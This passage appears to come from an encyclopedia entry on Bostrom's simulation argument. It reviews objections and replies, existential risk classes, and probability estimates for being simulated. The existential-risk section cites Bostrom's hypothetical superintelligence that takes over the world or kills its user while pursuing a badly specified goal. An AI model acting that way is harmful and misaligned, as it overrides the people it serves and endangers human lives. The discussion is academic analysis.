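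The example also weakens Bostrom's argument from bets, because a bet can pay off for most people and still be a bad one for somebody who knows that she is unusual. If everybody bet on being a suman, more than 85% would win. But if Rat is already confident that she is simulated, she would be foolish to make that bet, because a simulated C is not a suman.

Weatherson thinks Bostrom probably has a different reading in mind, on which the principle governs what we should believe before taking account of the details of our own lives. To reach Bostrom's conclusion, we must then assume that these details are neutral, meaning they make it neither more nor less probable that we are simulated. Weatherson sees no good reason to assume this. Even if each of our experiences were neutral by itself, together they might not be. And lacking a reason to think the evidence favours one side is not itself a reason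 to think it favours neither.

He also argues that a simulated person may have the same experiences as we do but different evidence. Some philosophers hold that when you see a dagger, the dagger is part of your evidence. A simulated person sees only a simulated dagger. On W. V. O. Quine's view, our evidence is the stimulation of our sense organs, and a simulated person has no sense organs. If either view is right, our evidence rules out our being simulated. Weatherson concludes only that a person who knows that most people like her are simulated may reasonably be confident that she is human, though she is not obliged to be.

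### Bostrom's reply and the hall of mirrors

Bostrom (2005) replied in the same journal with *The simulation argument*. He agrees that the principle gives a conditional credence, meaning what you should believe given the share of simulated people and before any other relevant evidence. Further evidence can change that credence. Bostrom does not need the evidence to be perfectly neutral, as long as it is weak. Suppose there are 999,999 simulated people for each real one, and some feature of your life is a thousand times as common among real people as among simulated ones. The odds are still about a thousand to one that you are simulated.

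As for evidence that simulated people would lack, Bostrom points out that we sometimes have reason to distrust our senses about a particular matter. Someone who knows she is in a hall of mirrors should not assume that each figure she sees is a person. Similarly, if we knew that nearly everyone with experiences like ours was simulated, seeing two hands would be poor evidence that they were not simulated. We could still trust our eyes about most other things.

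Neither point explains why being a C should count against being a suman but not against being simulated. One answer is that ancestor-simulations imitate real lives, so evenings like Rat's should be about as common inside them as outside. If nine million of ten million people are simulated, and one in a million of each group is a C, then the roughly nine million sumans include only one C (the human one), while the roughly one million hims include nine. Being a C is therefore about 81 times as common among hims as among sumans, which makes it strong evidence against being a suman. But it is equally common among simulated and real people, so it is not evidence against being simulated. This is the positive reason Weatherson asked for, at least where the simulations resemble real history.

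His point about different evidence is harder to answer, because philosophers still disagree about what evidence is. But the view that seeing your hands shows you aren't simulated is awkward, because billions of simulated people would reason the same way from experiences that feel the same to them, and they would all be wrong.

### Do we trust the evidence selectively?

The estimates of posthuman computing power come from physics, and we learned our physics by observing the world around us. If we are in a simulation, these observations may tell us little about the world outside. Weatherson mentions this worry and thinks it harmless, since if we are simulated, the proportion of simulated people is probably even higher than our evidence suggests. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, makes it the main objection. According to Birch, these three claims cannot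 all be true, and Bostrom has to reject one of them:

- We have good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computation.
- Our evidence does not support any claim that bears on whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have two real human hands.
- We know at least as much about what our own bodies are made of as about the physical limits of computation.

Bostrom needs good evidence about computing to argue that one of the three alternatives must hold. But the indifference principle does not apply if we have good evidence that our hands are real. Bostrom must therefore deny that we have such evidence, and hold that we know more about the computers of the far future than about our own hands. Birch calls this selective scepticism and finds no good reason for it.

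Bostrom answers this type of objection in the FAQ. If we are in a simulation, then the underlying reality permits simulations and (3) is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is reliable and the original argument works. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives is true.

The first half of this reply depends on whether (3) says that we live in a simulation or that almost everyone does, since the first could be true without the second. Birch points out that the computers outside might be so much weaker than ours appear to be that simulating just one of us took a machine the size of a galaxy. The powerful computers that seem possible in our world don't put a lower limit on the power of those outside, because a simulator can create the appearance of such machines without building them. Bostrom's two cases therefore establish only that either we are simulated, or (1), (2)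 or the statement about f_sim is true.

Birch argues that this weaker result does not determine how confident we should be that we are simulated. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry the DNA sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. You have learned only that if you are not a carrier, the figure is 60%. Birch doubts that your credence in being a carrier must then be at least 0.6.

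If we accept the original principle and the conditional statement is all you have learned, your credence that you are a carrier must be at least 0.6. The statement can be true in two ways. Either the figure is 60%, in which case your credence should be 0.6, or it is something else and you are a carrier, in which case your credence should be 1. Any mixture of 0.6 and 1 is at least 0.6. When a reader put this to Birch in an online discussion, Birch accepted that the reasoning was valid but denied that it used all the evidence. If the figure is 60%, your information is accurate, and accurate information is much more likely to reach a non-carrier. Birch argued that our evidence about the share of simulated people is likewise much more likely to be accurate if we are not simulated. So even if the share is x, our credence in being simulated may reasonably be lower than x.

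Birch is right that this matters, but the effect would have to be enormous for us to avoid Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose there are a billion simulated people for each real one, and only one simulated person in a thousand has accurate evidence about the computers outside. Among people with accurate evidence, the simulated would still outnumber the real by a million to one. One in a thousand is also a low estimate for ancestor-simulations, because simulators who want to recreate their own past have a reason to let simulated physicists discover the physics that their ancestors discovered.

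This also explains how we could know more about computers than about our hands. A physicist in a faithful simulation would be right about how much computing a planet-sized machine can do in the outside world, because the simulation copies that world's physics, but she would be wrong if she inferred from looking at her hands that they were not simulated. Bostrom's position is therefore stronger than Birch's for ancestor-simulations, although the two cases in the FAQ are not enough by themselves to show this. Birch's objection remains strong for simulations made by beings whose world is nothing like ours, because we have no evidence about their computers and so can't estimate how many people they simulate.

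### Carlsmith's two types of argument

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, a doctoral thesis, suggests avoiding this dispute. Carlsmith calls Bostrom's a Type 1 argument, because it begins from the claim that mature civilizations will have vast computing power. Anyone who makes such an argument must explain why we should trust estimates of what a planet-sized computer can do while doubting that the stars we see are real. (In simulations of the kind Bostrom describes, they might not be.)

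The conclusion of a Type 2 argument is only that we can give almost no credence to the claim that nearly everyone like us is simulated but we are not. The argument includes no claim about computing power. Suppose your credence that there are 999,999 simulated people for each real one is 0.2. Then your credence that this is so and that you are real can be at most one in five million. A person who distrusts Bostrom's estimates can accept this constraint and give little credence to there being so many simulations. Thomas uses the same constraint to argue from expected numbers that we are almost certainly simulated.

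Carlsmith originally made this case without an indifference principle. He compared only the prior probabilities of worlds with the same structure, meaning how probable those worlds are before we observe anything. The thesis brings back a limited form of indifference, for someone who knows only that she seems to live early in her civilization's history and what share of such people are simulated. It then uses prior probabilities to argue that the rest of her evidence should not change her credence.

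In the main example, there is one real planet and a billion simulated ones. On every planet, the government announces that its people are real and will one day run a billion simulations of their past, none of which will reproduce the books on anyone's shelves. Seeing the books on your own shelf doesn't show that you are real, even though the announcement implies that no simulation will contain them. You would hear the same announcement on every planet, and before you had seen anything, your books were no more likely to be on the real planet than on any particular simulated one. You are therefore still equally likely to be on any of the planets, and your chance of being on the real one is about one in a billion.

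This gives a clearer reason than the junk-DNA analogy for treating the details of our lives as neutral, but it does not settle what evidence is. Someone who thinks real people have evidence that simulated people lack can agree that your experiences are equally likely on every planet and still deny that your evidence is equally likely on all of them. Carlsmith concedes this but finds the position hard to maintain in another case.

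A scientist is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly her present experiences. She would be rash to feel sure that she is the original. Even Birch allows that exact duplicates might know what the world around them was like without being able to tell which of them they were, though Birch thinks posthumans are unlikely to make any. Carlsmith then supposes that the copies are slightly imperfect, so that each sees a different random pattern of specks of light. It would be strange if this made the scientist confident that she was the original.

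A drawback of the Type 2 argument is that it depends on which possible worlds we treat as equally probable. Bostrom's principle avoided the puzzle about the cubes by comparing people within one world, whereas Carlsmith compares whole worlds, and it is often unclear which are similar enough to be treated this way. Carlsmith thinks the argument applies even to a future in which humans simulate only squid-people with tentacles. You can see that you have no tentacles, so you are not one of them. But in another world with the same structure, some other species simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid-people, and you might be one of those humans. Carlsmith is unsure how much further the argument extends.

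## Dividing belief among the three alternatives, and what the first says about extinction

Proposition (1) concerns civilizations in general. To draw a conclusion about our own future from it, Bostrom needs one more step:

Cr(DOOM | f_P ≈ 0) ≈ 1

DOOM is the hypothesis that humankind will go extinct before reaching a posthuman stage. If you learned that almost no civilizations at our level ever become posthuman, you should be almost certain that ours won't either, because we know of nothing that specially protects our species. This reasoning resembles the bland indifference principle, but applies to civilizations instead of people.

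Evidence about us in particular could justify a credence in DOOM that differs from the share of civilizations that fail. If we discovered that a giant meteor was about to hit the Earth, our credence should be higher than that share. Evidence could also favor our success, but it would have to be very strong to outweigh a high failure rate. If one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, we would need evidence about a thousand times as common among the successes as among the failures to reach even odds. Our survival so far isn't such evidence, because every civilization at our level has survived this far, including those about to fail. Bostrom thinks we have no evidence that we are more or less likely to fail than other civilizations at our level.

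DOOM does not specify when extinction happens. Humankind might stay at its present level of technology, or somewhat above it, for a very long time before dying out. Bostrom says (1) could also be true because technological civilization tends to collapse, after which primitive societies might live on Earth indefinitely. This case fits the formula only if DOOM includes the eventual end of those societies, perhaps hundreds of millions of years from now. Alternative (1) directly supports only the weaker claim that we will almost certainly never become posthuman.

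Alternative (1) also does not specify a cause. Bostrom finds it most natural to suppose that some powerful technology destroys us, such as self-replicating microscopic robots that feed on organic matter. There is some reason to agree, since the cause has to stop nearly every civilization. Asteroids strike too haphazardly to do that, but civilizations that keep advancing may well all discover the same dangerous technologies. However, (1) would also be true if some obstacle halted progress everywhere without causing extinction.

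Human extinction would not by itself make (1) true. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, point out that other civilizations could simulate us even if we died out. Visitors might find our DNA long afterwards and recreate us, or a distant civilization might simulate many possible species to estimate how common intelligent life is.

### Which existential risks count towards (1)

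Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It divides these risks into four classes, and a posthuman civilization arises in two of them.

| Class | What happens | Examples | Posthuman stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war, an engineered virus, the shutdown of our simulation | Not reached, if the disaster comes first |
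| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress | Never reached |
| Shriek | A posthuman world realizes only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One human mind, copied into a computer, takes over the world | Reached |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses what we value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on unproductive pleasures | Reached |

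Only bangs and crunches count towards (1), and Bostrom considers crunches much less probable than bangs. Someone who expects a permanent tyranny with mature technology expects an existential catastrophe, but that expectation gives them no reason to believe (1).

A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, is harder to classify. Bostrom lists it as a bang, giving the example of a machine told to solve a mathematical problem that turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He also lists it as a shriek, in which the machine takes over and pursues its faulty goals. In a footnote he considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and decides that this would be a shriek if the machine counted as a form of posthumanity.

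The answer depends on what "posthuman" means. In 2002 Bostrom used the word for a society of greatly enhanced beings that we might one day become, whereas the simulation argument defines the posthuman stage by its technology. A machine that can rebuild the solar system has the technology, even if no humans are left. It could also run ancestor-simulations. If we counted its victims simply as a civilization that failed, (1) could be true while simulated people vastly outnumbered real ones, and the formula for f_sim would miss them. It is therefore better to count any successor with mature technology as posthuman. On this reading, human extinction of this kind is evidence against (1), and what matters next is whether the machine would want to run simulations. (In the FAQ, Bostrom suggests that the possibility of being simulated might itself influence what a superintelligence chooses to do.)

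In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also writes that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four classes of disaster, so it is not his credence in DOOM, let alone in (1).

### Credences that must sum to at least 1

Anyone who fully accepts the simulation argument must give the three alternatives credences that sum to at least 1. The sum can be higher, because more than one alternative may be true.

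Suppose you are 80% confident that humanity will become posthuman. If (1) is true, this almost certainly won't happen, so your credence in (1) can be at most about 0.2, and your credences in (2) and (3) must add up to at least 0.8. If your credence in (3) is only 0.01, your credence in (2) must be at least 0.79. You must then think it likely that hardly any advanced civilization runs many simulations of its past.

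Two people can both put our risk of extinction at about 20% and have different credences in (1). One might be sure that 80% of civilizations become posthuman and that ours is typical, which gives (1) a credence of zero. The other might think there is an 80% chance that nearly all civilizations become posthuman and a 20% chance that nearly none do, which gives (1) a credence of 0.2. Even someone who is sure that 90% of civilizations fail to become posthuman should reject (1), because the other 10% could still produce enormous numbers of simulated people.

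New evidence about the risks shifts credence between the alternatives. In Bostrom's example, discovering hazards so hard to avoid that they destroy practically every advanced civilization would make (1) more probable and the others less so. If instead we came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, (1) would become less probable and the others more so, including the alternative that we are simulated. A person who began with a credence of one third in each alternative and then ruled out (1) would end with one half in each of the others, provided the evidence favoured neither.

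### Why Bostrom hopes that we are simulated

Near the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom says we may hope that (3) is true because that would make (1) less probable. If almost everyone is simulated, some civilizations must have survived long enough to build the simulations.

Bostrom adds, however, that simulating a posthuman civilization might take far too much computing power, so simulators might stop each simulation just before its inhabitants become posthuman. Many real civilizations would then have become posthuman, making (1) false, but simulated people would have as little chance of a posthuman future as if (1) were true. In that case, Bostrom's best hope is that (2) is true, because we could then be real and survive.

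The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel hopes for the opposite. In *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation* (2024), he argues that if we are simulated, there is a substantial chance that our world is very small or very brief, perhaps a single city or a few minutes with false memories of a longer past. Even a large and stable simulation would be troubling, because its makers could presumably have prevented a great deal of suffering and chose not to. His hope conflicts with Bostrom's less than it seems to, because they are making different comparisons. Schwitzgebel compares a simulated world with an ordinary one on "a large, stable rock", while Bostrom compares (3) with the other alternatives that his argument leaves open, one of which is almost certain failure.

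Bostrom partly answers the worry about small simulations by pointing out that there would have to be about 100 billion simulations of a single person's life for each ancestor-simulation before most simulated people lived in the one-person kind. Schwitzgebel replies that small simulations need fewer resources, so there may be many more of them. But a simulated life takes roughly the same amount of brain computation in either kind, so simulators who devoted equal resources to both would create roughly equal numbers of people. Very brief simulations are harder to dismiss, because the computation for one fifty-year life could instead produce about five million people who each exist for five minutes. Whether you are likely to be one of them depends on whether we should count people or moments of experience.

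### Could nearly every civilization abstain?

For (2) to be true, advanced civilizations must be very much alike in their lack of interest in running simulations. Suppose half of all civilizations become posthuman, the interested ones run an average of a trillion simulations each, and every history, real or simulated, has the same population. Then more than 99% of people will be simulated unless fewer than about one in five billion posthuman civilizations is interested.

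Bostrom considers two explanations for such uniformity. Advanced civilizations might all conclude that running ancestor-simulations is wrong because of the suffering inside them. He doubts this, since we usually think it good that the human race exists, and moral agreement would not stop the few who disagreed unless there were also an effective ban. Alternatively, posthumans might lose interest. They may know too much to learn anything from simulating their ancestors, and they may find direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres a more efficient source of pleasure than any game. Either way, he infers, posthuman societies would not contain fairly wealthy individuals who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

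Self-preservation might be a more widely shared motive. Greene (2018) argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that a civilization about to switch on its first ancestor-simulations has to consider that this might end its own world. Every computation inside a simulation ultimately runs on the computers outside it, so if simulated people run simulations whose inhabitants run more, the outer computers will eventually run out of capacity. Programmers normally stop a runaway program. The simulators could instead change the physics inside, or the inhabitants' desires, so that nobody builds simulations, but this would ruin a simulation meant for historical research. Programming the new simulations to stop before they contain further simulations does not remove the worry, because it is evidence that the civilization's own simulators did the same.

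Greene sees a similar danger in physics experiments that could reveal whether we are simulated, since a simulation whose inhabitants know the truth no longer resembles real history. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a decisive experiment, although he doubts that we could design one. He considers philosophical arguments safe because people in real civilizations would make them too.

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, develops Greene's point into a case for (2). No civilization can be sure that it is real, so all of them have the same reason to abstain from running simulations. Even if a civilization's first simulations cause no trouble, their inhabitants may create more, until one overloads the computers outside the civilization's world or leads somebody there to intervene. Cheaper computing would not remove the danger, since a simulated civilization can measure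 only the resources that seem to exist in its own world. Harris also considers the objection that humans are reckless about nuclear weapons and climate change, and replies that those are collective action problems, in which each country gains by doing what harms everyone, whereas nobody gains by running a simulation that ends their world.

Bostrom replies on the argument's website that a few exceptions would defeat this case. Most people like us could still be simulated if a small minority of civilizations thought simulations worth the risk, or if individuals sometimes ran them against their civilization's interests. Harris gives civilizations a reason not to run simulations, but (2) requires almost all of them to act on that reason and to restrain every member who doesn't.

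Abstaining from ancestor-simulations might also add little safety. If Bostrom's estimates are roughly right, an ancestor-simulation would occupy only a tiny part of a planet-sized computer, and using that computer for anything else would burden the simulators just as much. A civilization afraid of exhausting its simulators' resources should therefore avoid building such computers. The fear also depends on some other civilizations running simulations, because if none did, nobody would be simulated. Greene notes a related instability, in that deciding to run simulations raises the risk by making it more probable that you are in one, while deciding against them lowers it.

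### How confident are philosophers that we are simulated?

At the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends dividing credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which puts the probability that we are simulated at about one third. According to Harris, Bostrom put it at about 20% in a 2005 essay. In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number, partly because it would suggest false precision. He notes that many people accept the argument and find it obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which one it is.

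In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers estimates a chance of "at least 25 percent or so" that we are simulated, while Schwitzgebel puts it at 0.1% to 1%. These figures include simulations of every kind, so they are not exactly credences in (3). Still, someone who shares Schwitzgebel's estimate must either give (1) and (2) a combined credence of about 0.99 or doubt a premise of Bostrom's argument, such as substrate-independence.

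Since the bland indifference principle does not cover this choice, Bostrom's even split rests only on our ignorance, and the result depends on how we list the possibilities. The astronomer David Kipping lists them differently. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, combines (1) and (2) into a single hypothesis, that nobody ever runs such simulations, and gives it the same prior probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. If there are N simulated worlds and one real one under the second hypothesis, the probability that we are in the real world is

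1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With 999 simulated worlds, the probability that we are not simulated is 0.5005. The probability that we are simulated approaches one half as the number of simulated worlds grows, but it always stays below one half. Kipping also repeats the calculation using the fact that our world has produced no simulations, and the answer hardly changes.

Kipping's calculation shows that we need not be confident that we are simulated, even if one hypothesis implies a large number of simulations, when we are unsure of that hypothesis. It gives no independent reason to prefer one half to one third, because the same method with three equal priors gives just under one third. Kipping mentions that one might also give the simulation hypothesis a lower prior because it is more complicated.

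Thomas's result moves belief much further from the even split. Thomas proves that the odds of our being simulated are at least as high as the expected number of simulated people for each real person, calculated on the assumption that we are real. In Thomas's example, if we are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody like us is ever simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the odds are at least 10 to 1 that we are simulated.

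Being real in a world without simulations is nine times as probable as being real in a world with them. Being simulated in a world with simulations is 100 times as probable as being real in it, because it contains 100 simulated people for each real one. The probabilities of these three possibilities are therefore in the ratio 9 : 1 : 100.

Bostrom's even split is consistent with this theorem, but it implies a very low credence in (3) on the assumption that you are real. Suppose that (3) means a million simulated people for each real one, and that the other alternatives mean none. If your credence in (3) is one third, it must fall to about one in two million when you assume you are real. Thomas thinks we should estimate this second probability from ordinary evidence about technology and human motives, which we can trust if we are real. It is hard to see how that evidence could justify such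 a low figure.

A high risk of extinction would not do much to weaken Thomas's conclusion either. If we are real and there is a 99.9% chance that no simulations ever exist, but a 0.1% chance of a billion simulated people for each real one, the expected ratio of simulated to real people is still a million to one. To resist the conclusion, we would have to think a future with so many simulated people almost impossible, or have other evidence that we are real. Kipping avoids it by fixing the probability that simulations exist at one half before asking whether we are real. The two methods start from different probabilities, and the theorem doesn't determine which method we should use.

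### Would running simulations show that we are simulated?

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if we ever create our own ancestor-simulations, we will have strong evidence against (1) and (2) and will have to conclude that we are simulated. Greene and Kipping agree. Thomas says this conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because creating ancestor-simulations should raise the odds that we are simulated only if simulated people are more likely than real people to create them.

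Simulated worlds may be much less likely than real ones to run simulations. Thomas imagines a real world that runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more, which run none. There are 10,100 simulated worlds, but only 100 of them run simulations. If all the worlds had equal populations, someone who knew this structure would begin with odds of 10,100 to 1 in favour of being simulated. On finding that her own world ran simulations, she should lower them to 100 to 1.

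The discovery can still raise the odds for someone less certain. If she had thought it equally likely that there were no simulations anywhere, she would have started at about even odds. Running simulations would rule that out and leave her at 100 to 1. The overall effect therefore depends on how much credence she gave (1) and (2) beforehand, and on how often simulated civilizations run simulations of their own.

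Simulated civilizations may very rarely run simulations of their own if simulators step in to prevent it, as Bostrom suggests in the FAQ. If there were a million simulated civilizations for each real one that ran simulations, and only one simulated civilization in a million ran its own, then successfully running ours would leave us with even odds of being simulated. If simulators always intervened in time, running ours would show that we were real.
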